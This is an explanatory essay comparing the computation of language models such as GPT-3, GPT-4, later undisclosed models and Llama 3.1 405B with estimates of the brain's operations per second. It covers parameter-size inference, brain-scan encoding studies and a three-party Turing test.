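### Is the closeness a coincidence?

In 2023, a contributor to an online forum asked whether it was a coincidence that GPT-3 and the human brain need similar amounts of computation. The contributor estimated that GPT-3 needs 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s and compared this with the figures for emulating a brain, which start at 10^15 FLOP/s.

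Both GPT-3 numbers come from confusing a count with a rate. GPT-3 needs about 10^15 FLOPs in total to process a long text, however many seconds that takes. The 10^30 seems to come from treating the training total, about 3 × 10^23 FLOPs, as a rate per second and multiplying it by the number of seconds in several months. The range from 10^15 to 10^30 is also not narrow, since its ends differ by a factor of 10^15.

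Paul Christiano, one of the experts Carlsmith had consulted, redid the comparison. He took GPT-3 to have about 2 × 10^11 parameters and to need four FLOPs for each, or roughly 10^12 FLOPs per token. To match a person writing one token per second, GPT-3 would therefore need roughly 10^12 FLOP/s. This is two to three orders of magnitude below the 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s that Christiano considered a plausible estimate of the brain's useful computation.

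Christiano's figure of four FLOPs per parameter is twice the standard count. He gave no source for it, and another reader asked him for one. He may have doubled the count because Kaplan and colleagues describe it as "add-multiply operations", which a reader could take to mean two FLOPs each, but their detailed table shows that they had already counted both the addition and the multiplication. The error hardly affects his conclusion because he assumed a slow pace of one token per second. At speech pace, the standard count gives 1.2 × 10^12 FLOP/s, almost the same as his result.

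People found GPT-3 notable because it was starting to show human-like abilities, and Christiano thought it unsurprising that this happened at around human levels of compute. He expected the trend to continue as models grew towards the brain's level. In 2017 he had given this about a 50 per cent chance, and by 2023 he was considerably more confident. The essay *scaling hypothesis* makes a similar case by comparing dates. Forecasts like Moravec's predicted that the first systems somewhat below human level would appear in the 2020s, and GPT-3 arrived in 2020.

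A person with no idea whether human-like writing would take 10^6 or 10^20 FLOP/s should be impressed that the answer came within a factor of a thousand of a brain estimate made decades earlier. But the estimate is not very precise as a forecast of when something will happen. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, a factor of 100 corresponds to about 13 years and a factor of 1,000 to about 20. Christiano similarly said that comparisons with biology can date AI progress to within ten years at best and were becoming less useful as advanced AI drew nearer.

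The comparison also depends on what "human levels of compute" means. In his study for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith warned that the brain's FLOP/s "equivalent" can mean several different things, and he did not try to estimate it. Christiano compared GPT-3 with the productive computation of the whole brain, most of which GPT-3 did not need to reproduce.

### Should only the language areas count?

GPT-3 does not see, walk or control a body, so it may be fairer to compare it with the parts of the brain that handle language. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes and the writer Jacob Cannell argued about this comparison in 2023.

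Byrnes supposed that the cortex performs 10^14 FLOP/s and that a tenth of it does the kind of linguistic and conceptual work GPT-3 does. He guessed that thinking a thought takes about 0.3 seconds:

10^14 FLOP/s × 10% × 0.3 seconds = 3 × 10^12 FLOPs

For GPT-3, he treated one forward pass and one backward pass as the equivalent of a thought, and estimated that both take 3 × 10^11 FLOPs. By these figures, GPT-3 does a comparable amount of thinking with a tenth of the computation.

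Cannell replied that two passes through GPT-3 would take closer to 8 × 10^11 FLOPs. He also thought the whole brain might perform only 10^13 FLOP/s, in which case the language areas would need 3 × 10^11 FLOPs for the same thought. Given how uncertain the brain figures are, he concluded that GPT-3 and the language areas use about the same amount of compute.

By the standard count, GPT-3's forward and backward passes together take about 10^12 FLOPs, which is more than both men estimated. But GPT-3 runs only the forward pass when it answers a question, and Byrnes's figure is nearly right for that pass alone. His 0.3 seconds is also about how long a person speaking at 3.3 tokens per second takes to produce one token, so his calculation in effect compares GPT-3 with the brain at the pace of speech.

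The brain's side of the calculation has two uncertain inputs, the brain's total operations per second and the share used for language. The table gives GPT-3's 1.2 × 10^12 FLOP/s at speech pace as a multiple or fraction of their product.

| Share of the brain | Whole brain at 10^13 | Whole brain at 10^14 | Whole brain at 10^16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 1/9 | 1/86 | 1/8,600 |
| One tenth | 1.2 times | 1/9 | 1/860 |
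| One hundredth | 12 times | 1.2 times | 1/86 |

If the brain's total is low, counting only the language areas can eliminate the gap between GPT-3 and the brain. If the total is 10^16 operations per second, GPT-3 still uses far less than those areas, even assuming that language takes up only a hundredth of the brain.

### A larger network that learns from less text

Cannell mainly tried to explain why the brain and GPT-3 would be built so differently if they do similar work. He described the brain's network as large and sparse and GPT-3's as small and dense, and he thought the two could end up performing similar numbers of operations. If a tenth of the brain's 10^14 synapses serve language, that makes 10^13, almost 60 times GPT-3's number of parameters. But a typical synapse receives a spike only once every one to ten seconds, so most are inactive during any given thought, whereas GPT-3 uses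 nearly all its parameters for every token.

Cannell thinks the advantage of a larger network is that it learns more from each example. Experiments by Kaplan and colleagues give this some support, since their larger language models needed less text to reach the same performance. Cannell estimated that GPT-3 had trained on almost a thousand times as much text as a person takes in. The actual ratio may be higher. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, or about 225 billion words, which is more than 2,000 times the roughly 100 million words researchers use to give a model a realistic childhood's worth of language. If Cannell is right, GPT-3's small size doesn't show that its design is better than the brain's, because it needed the extra text to compensate for being small.

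Sparseness also affects what counts as an operation. Graphics chips are built to multiply whole grids of numbers, including the zeros. Cannell calculated that simulating the brain's connections on such chips would take about 10^17 FLOP/s, even if only 10^14 of those did anything useful. The brain figures in the table leave out this wasted work, but GPT-3's figure includes every multiplication, whether or not it affects the answer.

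Byrnes disagreed. He argued that if the brain had so many synapses in order to save operations, it should need fewer operations per thought than GPT-3, but he calculated that it needed more. Cannell could still be right if the brain's knowledge of language were much more complicated than GPT-3's, but Byrnes doubted that it was. He thought people outperform language models mainly because they learn differently, and that the amount of information they store matters little.

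Another participant objected that Byrnes was assuming his conclusion by using the size of a 2022 language model to estimate how much the language areas store. That estimate is valid only if such a model already contains all the knowledge that human-level language requires. The 2020 test results partly support this objection, because a system that cannot identify whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences lacks part of what the language areas do. But GPT-3 could answer trivia questions on more subjects than most people know about, so it also stored much that no single brain does.

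### What brain scans can and cannot settle

Byrnes arrived at his figure of one tenth by adding up areas that scans and studies of brain injuries have linked to language or general knowledge. These include the hippocampus, which is important for memory, and parts of the prefrontal cortex. Neuroscientists usually use the term "language network" for a narrower set of areas. *Probabilistic atlas for the language network based on precision fMRI data* (Lipkin, Tuckute and colleagues, 2022) combined scans of more than 800 people to map how likely each part of the brain is to belong to that network.

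The language network's edges differ from person to person. One part of *Situating the left-lateralized language network in the broader organization* maps the network separately in five people. All five had prominent regions in the same four places on the left side, three in the frontal lobe and one towards the back of the temporal lobe, along with two smaller regions. Several other regions appeared in only three or four of them. Any figure for the network's size therefore depends partly on which regions a researcher includes. Converting size into operations also requires assuming that all brain tissue computes at the same rate.

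A narrow definition may not suit GPT-3, because it could add numbers and recall historical facts, and people presumably use more than their language network for both. One tenth is a reasonable guess for GPT-3's mix of abilities, but nobody has measured it.

Cannell also relied on brain scans for his claim that language models and the language areas compute much the same thing. In these experiments, people read or listen to text in a scanner while researchers record the activity of thousands of small blocks of brain tissue. The researchers give the same text to a language model, fit a formula that predicts each block's activity from the numbers inside the model, and test the formula on text not used in the fitting. Martin Schrimpf and colleagues reported in 2021 that the best models predicted the brain's responses about as well as the noise in the recordings allowed.

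That limit, called the noise ceiling, is lower than it may sound. Researchers estimate it from how well other people's scans predict one person's brain activity, as *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (2025) explains. A model at the ceiling predicts that activity about as well as the other people's scans do, and both may miss a lot. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) leaves out blocks with a ceiling below 0.05, which suggests how weak the usable signal can be. The ceiling is only an estimate, and *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) examines how far researchers can trust it.

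Still, the resemblance seems related to language ability. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* found that models altered to predict brain activity less well also got worse at language, while models altered to predict it better improved. This is stronger evidence for Cannell's view than a correlation alone.

Similarity between the brain and a model does not establish that they work in the same way. Byrnes imagined scientists who had never thought of convolutional networks, which apply the same small pattern detectors across an image. If the visual cortex were such a network, these scientists could compare it with a simpler design, find similar features at similar stages and wrongly conclude that the brain used the simpler design. Cannell also thought the brain almost certainly learns language by predicting what comes next, as GPT-3 does. But *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes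 work by Merlin and Toneva in which the match between models and the brain's language regions persisted after they accounted for how well the models predicted the next word, so something besides next-word prediction must contribute to the match.

The main problem with using brain scans to compare amounts of computation is that small models predict brain activity so well. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) found that models with 3 billion parameters predicted it as well as models with 7 to 14 billion, including in the language regions. Predictions became clearly worse only at 1 billion. More training text also soon stops helping. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, Hosseini and colleagues found that 100 million words were enough to bring a model close to the best scores.

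At speech pace, a 3-billion-parameter model performs about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, one fiftieth of what the language areas would perform if they were a tenth of a brain running at 10^13. It is more likely that the scans are too coarse to register much of what those areas compute than that the areas do far more arithmetic than their job requires. Models with 14 billion parameters are generally more capable than models with 3 billion, yet the two predict brain activity equally well, so the scores do not reflect whatever makes the larger models better. The scans therefore cannot be used to determine whether GPT-3 uses a tenth as much computation as the language areas, as Byrnes calculated, or about the same amount, as Cannell believed.

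## GPT-4 and later undisclosed models: inferring size from price, speed and knowledge

Anyone can work out GPT-3's operations from three published numbers. OpenAI stopped publishing these numbers with GPT-4, released in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety. According to the survey *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), OpenAI has not published parameter counts for GPT-4's successors either. Outsiders have to rely on leaks or infer a model's size from its price, speed and knowledge.

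### The reported design of GPT-4

The first detailed claim came in June 2023 from George Hotz, founder of the self-driving company Comma.ai, who described GPT-4 as eight networks of 220 billion parameters each. In July, Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, gave a fuller account for paying subscribers of the newsletter SemiAnalysis, and its details soon leaked. The news site The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) lists them: about 1.8 trillion parameters in 120 layers, with 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, two of which process any given token. Epoch AI puts the attention part, which every token uses, at another 55 billion. These figures fit together:

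Total: 16 × 111 billion + 55 billion ≈ 1,830 billion parameters

Active: 2 × 111 billion + 55 billion ≈ 277 billion parameters

Epoch AI puts GPT-4's active parameter count at 275 billion, which people often round to 280 billion. At two FLOPs per active parameter, GPT-4 needs about 5.6 × 10^11 FLOPs per token. One summary of the leak that circulated online gives 560 teraFLOPs, which is a thousand times too high.

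GPT-4 therefore has ten times as many parameters as GPT-3 but performs only 1.6 times as many operations per token. It would have to generate about 18 tokens per second to reach the bottom of the range of brain estimates, and about 18,000 to reach the top.

| Speed | Tokens per second | GPT-4's FLOP/s | Share of 10^13 | Share of 10^16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech pace | 3.3 | 1.9 × 10^12 | 19% | 0.019% |
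| Thinking pace | 8.4 | 4.7 × 10^12 | 47% | 0.047% |
| Served to a very fast reader | 33 | 1.9 × 10^13 | 190% | 0.19% |

The last speed is what Patel and Wong thought a chatbot needs to keep up with people who read 1,000 words a minute. They reported, without giving an exact rate, that OpenAI served GPT-4 at human reading speed.

OpenAI has never confirmed any of this. A slide in an Nvidia keynote listed a "GPT-MoE" with 1.8 trillion parameters, which many people took to be GPT-4, according to Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4*. Nvidia sells chips to OpenAI and may have known the true figure, or it may have repeated the rumour. Hotz also speculated that GPT-4 produces 16 successive versions of its output, improving it each time. That would multiply the arithmetic by 16 and put GPT-4 within the range of brain estimates even if it produced text only as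 fast as people speak. But GPT-4 would then do about 25 times as much arithmetic as GPT-3, which is hard to reconcile with the leaked claim that it costs three times as much to run as the 175-billion-parameter Davinci, OpenAI's commercial version of GPT-3. According to the leak, even that threefold increase comes from larger clusters of chips and less efficient use of them.

### From speed and price to size

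A company that doesn't disclose a model's size still has to publish the model's price, and anyone can measure how fast it produces output. Erdil (2024) used both price and speed to estimate the size of the leading models in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, an Epoch AI article. Erdil (2025) set out the theory behind such estimates in *Inference economics of language models*.

Estimating a model's size from its speed starts with the time a chip needs to read the parameters from memory for each token. Meta's Llama 3 70B, a dense model, has 70 billion parameters, which take up 140 billion bytes at two bytes each. Nvidia's H100 chip reads about 3.3 trillion bytes per second. If a single H100 could hold the whole model, it would need 42 milliseconds to read it and could generate at most 24 tokens per second. Eight chips that each hold an eighth of the model need only about 5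 milliseconds, which allows about 190 tokens per second.

Adding chips eventually stops making a model faster, because the chips have to combine their partial results about four times in every layer, and this takes longer with more chips. In a simple version of Erdil's theory, Llama 3 70B runs fastest on about 26 chips, at roughly 235 tokens per second. The fastest provider using Nvidia chips reached about 150, so the theory is roughly right for a model whose size is public.

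A chip costs the same to rent however many users share it, so serving more users at once lowers the cost per token. An H100 can serve up to about 300 users with each reading of the parameters at almost no loss of speed. Beyond that, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck and everyone waits longer. Very fast service needs many chips and small groups of users, so each token costs more. A model of a given size therefore has a lowest possible cost per token at each speed, and that cost is higher for larger models.

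Erdil calculated these costs for GPT-4 and for hypothetical smaller versions of it, assuming Nvidia H200 chips at $3 an hour. He then compared the results with the speeds and prices of real models.

| Model | Tokens per second | Price per million output tokens | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | not given | $60 | 1.8 trillion (leaked) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | up to 55 | $30 | no estimate |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 version | 100 to 150 | $10 | about 200 billion |
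| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 60 | $15 | about 400 billion |

A model has to be much smaller than GPT-4 to write more than 100 tokens per second comfortably at GPT-4o's price. Allowing for some profit, Erdil estimated that GPT-4o is about an eighth of GPT-4's size, and warned that he could easily be wrong by a factor of two. His estimate for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet is weaker, because a company with very good engineering might just break even selling the original GPT-4 at Sonnet's speed and price. He put Sonnet well below GPT-4's size because he assumed that Anthropic makes a large profit, and because the model hardly slowed down when given texts of 100,000 tokens.

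Both estimates use GPT-4's leaked size of 1.8 trillion parameters as their reference, so if that figure is wrong, they are wrong too. A company can also speed a model up by storing each parameter in fewer bytes, which makes the model look smaller than it is.

Several readers asked Erdil how he could infer total parameters when only the active ones do arithmetic. In a reply published by Epoch AI, he explained that when many users share a set of chips, their tokens go to different experts, so the chips have to read nearly all the experts from memory. GPT-4 does as much arithmetic as a dense model with 275 billion parameters but needs as much memory traffic as one with 1.8 trillion. After also accounting for its depth and for communication between chips, he calculated that in fast service it behaves like a dense model with about 950 billion parameters. Speed is therefore a better guide to total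 size than to active size, but a comparison with the brain's operations per second needs the active size.

Estimating operations from total size requires guessing what share of the parameters is active. In an estimate of ChatGPT's energy use, Epoch AI assumed that GPT-4o had 400 billion parameters, the top of its range, and that a quarter were active. That gives 2 × 10^11 FLOPs per token, or 1.7 × 10^12 FLOP/s at thinking pace. Even on these deliberately high assumptions, GPT-4o used fewer FLOPs per token than GPT-3, a far weaker model from four years earlier.

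### Why models shrank after 2023

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had hinted at the change in April 2023. According to The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate*, he compared the race for more parameters to the old race for faster processor clocks, which had come to a dead end.

Erdil attributes much of the change to demand. After ChatGPT became popular, companies spent so much on running models that they could save money overall by training smaller ones on far more text than would minimize the training cost. They also used distillation, in which a small model learns to match the output of a large one. Research also encouraged the use of smaller models. The "Chinchilla" scaling laws, published by Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022, favoured smaller models and more text than the 2020 laws from Kaplan and colleagues, which had favoured very large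 models trained on relatively little text.

Reasoning tokens gave companies another reason to prefer smaller models. If a model writes ten reasoning tokens for every token the user sees, the cost per token matters more. Companies were also starting to use compute to generate training text, which let them increase training compute without enlarging the model.

Most of these changes add computation during training to reduce the computation needed to run the model. A running model's low operation count is partly a result of that extra computation in training, so it does not measure all the computation behind the model's abilities.

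Erdil did not expect models to keep shrinking, because the switch to the Chinchilla scaling laws could happen only once and better chips make larger models affordable. In December 2024, he gave about an 80 per cent chance that most models of the next generation would have more parameters than GPT-4, and a 60 per cent chance that the largest models would then grow less than tenfold over three years. Checking these forecasts requires a way to estimate the size of later models.

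### Counting obscure facts

A language model has to store facts such as the founding of Lawrence Heritage State Park in 1980, because it can't work them out the way it can work out a sum it has never seen. In controlled experiments, *Physics of Language Models* found that language models can store about two bits of knowledge per parameter, so a model that knows more obscure facts should have more parameters.

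Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, turned this into a measurement. Bojie Li, chief scientist of the company Pine AI, wrote 1,400 questions in seven grades of obscurity, running from the capital of Norway to the research fields of little-known computer scientists. He put them to open models of known size and fitted a line to the results. In the current version, the line is:

share of answers correct = 0.159 × log10(parameters in billions) + 0.242

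Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points to the share of questions answered correctly. Li uses this relationship to estimate a model's undisclosed size from its score. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 82.6 per cent correctly, which gives an estimate of about 4.7 trillion parameters.

Li's first version had estimated 9.7 trillion parameters for the same model, with a 90 per cent interval of 3.2 to 28.7 trillion, and the estimate spread widely online. Benjamin and Lawrence, in *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"* (2026), reran the code and found two serious problems. One was that the code raised negative scores to zero, although the paper claimed otherwise. Li had deducted a point for each wrong answer, and small models guess a lot, so they scored below zero on the hard questions. Removing the adjustment lowered the average for models under a billion parameters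 from about 0.05 to −0.39, but for models above 500 billion only from 0.57 to 0.51. The adjustment had therefore made the fitted line of score against size much too flat, so that a slightly better score implied a much larger model.

The other problem was that 131 questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. For example, Greenland was the only accepted answer to a question about which country Cape Simpson is in, but Alaska and Antarctica also have Cape Simpsons. With both problems corrected, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence did not believe that number either. They thought the basic idea was sound, but took the drop as evidence that the method is too sensitive to scoring choices.

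Li accepted the criticism, dropped the penalty and removed 89 questions. His new interval for GPT-5.5 is 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters. His tests show that the same answers can yield estimates from about 1 to 4.9 trillion, depending on the penalty and on whether low scores are raised to zero. For models of known size, the method is typically off by a factor of about 1.5, but some errors are much larger. It estimates DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, at 1.5 trillion. It estimates DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion, at 2.2 trillion when the model reasons before answering and at 181 billion when it does not. The method also underestimates models that decline to answer when unsure, which is probably why its estimate for Claude Opus falls from 892 billion for version 4.5 to 236 billion for version 4.8.

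Li's formula also provides a check on GPT-4's leaked parameter count. GPT-4 got 68.6 per cent of the questions right, which implies about 620 billion parameters, a third of the leaked figure. The interval around this estimate extends to about 2 trillion, so the leaked figure falls just inside it. GPT-4o got 65.4 per cent, which implies about 390 billion parameters, twice Erdil's estimate but within the error he allowed.

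The estimate for GPT-5 is about 2 trillion parameters, slightly above the leaked size of GPT-4, as Erdil forecast. The interval, from 0.6 to 6.3 trillion, is too wide to show whether he was right. The estimate grew by a factor of 2.4 from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, well short of ten, but his three-year forecast runs until 2028. Open models give firmer evidence that sizes are rising again. By Erdil's account, the best ones in December 2024 had 70 and 123 billion parameters, but by mid-2026 Li could test several with a trillion or more.

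### Total size does not determine operations per token

Counting facts has the same drawback as timing the output. Among the mixture-of-experts models that Li tested, total parameters explained 67 per cent of the variation in scores and active parameters explained 41 per cent. Facts seem to be spread across all the experts, including those not used for a given token. Benjamin and Lawrence agreed that, on these questions, a mixture of experts with 600 billion total parameters performs like a dense model of that size.

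Models differ greatly in the share of their parameters they use for each token. GPT-4 reportedly uses 15 per cent. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 has a trillion parameters but uses only 35 billion, or 3.5 per cent, according to Glenn Lockwood's notes on the model. It needs 7 × 10^10 FLOPs per token, a fifth of what GPT-3 needs. If GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters, it would need 2.8 × 10^12 FLOP/s at thinking pace if it uses 3.5 per cent of them, and 1.2 × 10^13 if it uses 15 per cent. Using the whole of Li's interval widens this range to between 9 × 10^11 and 4 × 10^13, so GPT-5.5 could be well below the brain range or some way inside it.

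Even less is known about the strongest public models at the end of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4, whose sizes are all secret. The programmer Simon Willison judged from the speed, price and knowledge of an earlier version, Fable 5, that it might be the largest model any company had released. Li estimates that Fable 5 has 3.5 trillion parameters, with an interval of 1.1 to 11.2 trillion. APXML's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists the September 2026 version at $50 per million output tokens. That is twice the price of Claude Opus 5, whose size is also secret, as *Claude Debuts Another Opus* notes.

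The price does give a rough upper limit on compute. At Erdil's $3 an hour, $50 rents an H200 for nearly 17 hours. The chip is rated at about 10^15 FLOP/s. If it achieves 5 to 30 per cent of that, as Epoch AI assumes for chips running models, it can perform between 3 × 10^12 and 1.8 × 10^13 FLOPs for each of the million tokens. At thinking pace, that is 2.5 × 10^13 to 1.5 × 10^14 FLOP/s. Fable 5.1 needs no more than this unless Anthropic sells at a loss or pays less for computing. It may need far less, because the same calculation for GPT-4o gives a limit 3 to 18 times higher than Epoch AI's estimate of what that model uses.

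### How large a model would have to be

To match a given estimate of the brain's operations per second, a model needs active parameters equal to that estimate divided by twice its tokens per second.

| Brain estimate, operations per second | Active parameters at speech pace | Active parameters at thinking pace | Multiple of GPT-4's active parameters, at thinking pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 1.5 trillion | 600 billion | 2 |
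| 10^14 | 15 trillion | 6 trillion | 21 |
| 10^15 | 150 trillion | 60 trillion | 215 |

A model with about twice as many active parameters as GPT-4 could match the lowest estimate of the brain's operations per second. Matching Moravec's estimate of 10^14 would take 6 trillion active parameters. Li's highest central estimate of total parameters in his main ranking is 5.3 trillion, for GPT-5.5 Pro, which would fall short even if every parameter were active. Matching Carlsmith's 10^15 would take a model far larger than any size inferred with these methods.

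Companies could build larger models if customers would pay for them. Erdil considered a version of GPT-4 scaled up 50 times, to around 100 trillion parameters. If the active share stayed the same, it would have about 14 trillion active parameters and perform 2.3 × 10^14 FLOP/s at thinking pace. He estimated that 2024 hardware could run it at 10 to 20 tokens per second for about $3,000 per million tokens. At thinking pace, that is roughly $90 an hour, and Erdil doubted that many customers would choose it over a smaller model that uses more tokens to reason.

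## Llama 3.1 405B: a model of known size in a Turing test

In July 2024, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model with 405 billion parameters, for anyone to download. In 2025, the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen entered it in a Turing test, and the people who questioned it could not reliably tell it from a person. Readers had earlier mistaken GPT-3's news articles for human writing, but they could not ask the model questions. Because Llama's size is public, we can calculate how many operations it uses and so have a count for a model that passed as human in live conversation.

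### How the test worked

In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, a person and a machine. Both try to seem human, and the interrogator decides which one is the person. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran this test in two studies and registered their hypotheses in advance. They recruited 126 undergraduates from the University of California San Diego for one study and 158 people for the other through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

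Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. Interrogators saw both chats side by side and had up to five minutes. Messages could be no longer than 300 characters. Across 1,023 games, the median conversation had eight messages and lasted 4.2 minutes.

The test also included GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 (an OpenAI model of undisclosed size) and ELIZA (a 1960s chatbot that picks out keywords and fills in ready-made replies). The basic prompt told the language models to convince the interrogator that they were human, and gave them the rules and some recent news. GPT-4.5 and Llama were also tested with a longer prompt, which *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) reproduces. The prompt describes a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old character who likes video games, uses some slang, never ends a sentence with a full stop and usually answers in fewer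 than five words.

An interrogator who is guessing will pick the machine half the time, so a machine indistinguishable from people should score about 50 per cent.

| Machine witness | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
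| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Llama's result is less certain among the students. They picked it over a fellow student in 49 of 108 games, which does not differ significantly from chance. But with so few games, students could still be able to identify the human up to 64 per cent of the time. GPT-4.5 did better than chance in both groups.

According to *Variations of the Turing Test in the Age of Internet* (2009), Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of about 10^9 would leave the average interrogator with at most a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, point out that this was a forecast and not his criterion for passing. Llama met the 70 per cent figure even without the persona, since interrogators were right 62 per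 cent of the time. But at two bytes per parameter it takes up 6.5 × 10^12 bits, which is about 6,500 times the storage Turing expected, if he meant bits.

### The arithmetic in one conversation

At two FLOPs per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B uses 8.1 × 10^11 FLOPs per token, more than twice as many as GPT-3. Generating tokens at speech pace takes 2.7 × 10^12 FLOP/s, which is 27 per cent of the lowest brain estimate and 0.027 per cent of the highest. Thinking pace takes 6.8 × 10^12 FLOP/s, still below the lowest brain estimate.

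Llama wrote less in the test than these rates imply. As the witness, it sent four of the eight messages in a typical conversation, and its prompt asked for replies of under 30 characters. At roughly ten tokens per message, it wrote about 40 tokens in five minutes, compared with the 1,000 a person would produce by talking.

Most of the arithmetic went into reading. The persona prompt is about 1,100 words long, mostly news and instructions, which is roughly 1,500 tokens. The eight messages add about 80:

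1,580 tokens × 8.1 × 10^11 FLOPs ≈ 1.3 × 10^15 FLOPs per conversation

This assumes that the computer keeps its intermediate results after reading the prompt, as language model software normally does. Otherwise, it would have to process the whole text again for each of the four replies. In 300 seconds, a brain performs 3 × 10^15 operations if it runs at 10^13 per second, and 3 × 10^18 if it runs at 10^16 per second.

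| What the count includes | Tokens | FLOPs | Share of 300 seconds at 10^13 | Share of 300 seconds at 10^16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama's replies only | 40 | 3.2 × 10^13 | 1% | 0.001% |
| Prompt and messages, processed once | 1,580 | 1.3 × 10^15 | 43% | 0.043% |
| Whole text processed again for each reply | 6,200 | 5.0 × 10^15 | 170% | 0.17% |

The middle row is the best estimate of the compute the test required, though the token counts are approximate. A lower figure could be justified, because much of the prompt told Llama about events after its training. The human witness had learned about those events before the test, and the brain's 300 seconds do not include that learning.

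There is also a case for counting only part of the brain's operations. If the conversation needed only a tenth of the human witness's brain, the share Byrnes assumed for GPT-3's kind of work, a brain running at 10^13 operations per second would have used 3 × 10^14 operations on the conversation, about a quarter of Llama's total. At 10^16 operations per second, it would have used more than 200 times Llama's total. Jones and Bergen did not compare computation.

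### The same model with a different prompt

The persona raised Llama's score from 38 to 56 per cent and GPT-4.5's from 36 to 73 per cent. It did not change the FLOPs per token. The description of the character's personality and writing style is about 150 words, or 200 tokens, so processing it took Llama about 1.6 × 10^14 FLOPs, an eighth of the total for the conversation.

The researchers chose this persona after trying five prompts and seven language models, so one could object that they supplied the skill that made the difference. Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs some kind of instructions, and that a language model with no prompt would fail trivially, for instance by admitting to being an AI. They add that developers could train the same behaviour into a model instead of prompting for it. Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026) did something similar in *HAL*. They identified traits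 that make conversation seem human, turned them into a score and trained models of several sizes to increase it. In their tests, people more often found a model trained this way human-like.

Jones and Bergen concede that the models could not easily work out for themselves how to seem human. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that they may lack "the ability to figure out what it would take to appear human-like".

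In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) gave a later model, ChatGPT 5.2, the description of the experiment that their human participants received and asked it to write its own prompt. They added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answers. They ran the test in Finnish and expected the model to fail, because it would have seen much less Finnish than English in training and because everyday Finnish differs markedly from the written language. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human, 16 picked the model and 3 were undecided. The result cannot be converted into operations because OpenAI has not published the model's size, but it weakens the objection that a researcher has to design the character.

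Because the prompt affected the score, Llama's result without a persona understates what it could achieve with 8.1 × 10^11 FLOPs per token. Its result with a persona may understate this too. Five prompts are not many, and a better one might have raised the score of Llama or of a smaller model.

### ELIZA's score

ELIZA does almost no arithmetic, yet interrogators picked it as the human slightly more often than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 without the persona did not score significantly higher than ELIZA in either group. The Prolific interrogators were right only 73 per cent of the time against ELIZA, so a program from the 1960s came close to fulfilling Turing's forecast. If the scores measured command of language, they would suggest that a language model's computation adds very little to it.

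Jones and Bergen found from the conversations that many people picked ELIZA as the human because it did not behave as they expected an AI to. Some thought it was too rude or sarcastic to be one. A helpful, articulate model can therefore score lower than a much cruder program because it sounds like a chatbot. GPT-4o's prompt also contributed a lot to its low score. In an earlier experiment that Jones and Bergen cite, GPT-4o had a persona and people took it for human 77 per cent of the time, although that test was easier because they had only one witness to judge.

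The researchers also used ELIZA to check that interrogators were not choosing at random. It scored well below 50 per cent in both groups, so the interrogators could detect at least some machines. The researchers argue that a machine cannot win half its games with superficial tricks alone, because each game pits it against a real person.

That argument is only partly convincing. Superficial tricks can still help a great deal when the witness writes only about 40 tokens. A character who answers in five words and claims to know little has few chances to make a revealing mistake. The human witnesses weren't given a character to play, and Jones and Bergen acknowledge that people might have matched GPT-4.5's score if they too had been told to act like an introverted 19-year-old.

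A machine can score 20 per cent with almost no computation, so scores near that level are a poor guide to how well a machine uses language. The comparison with the brain has to be based on the machines that reached 50 per cent.

### Longer conversations and harder questions

Within the five-minute limit, interrogators identified Llama more accurately in longer games, which suggested that more time might help them. Jones and Bergen therefore ran a third registered study, in which 205 Prolific participants had to talk for the full 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the study used GPT-5 instead.

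Interrogators picked Llama in 56 per cent of games, GPT-5 in 59 per cent and ELIZA in 17 per cent. The median conversation had 22 messages. Llama's operations barely increase, to about 1.4 × 10^15 FLOPs, because the prompt still accounts for most of the tokens. A brain at 10^13 operations per second performs 9 × 10^15 in 15 minutes, so Llama's total falls from 43 to about 15 per cent of the brain's.

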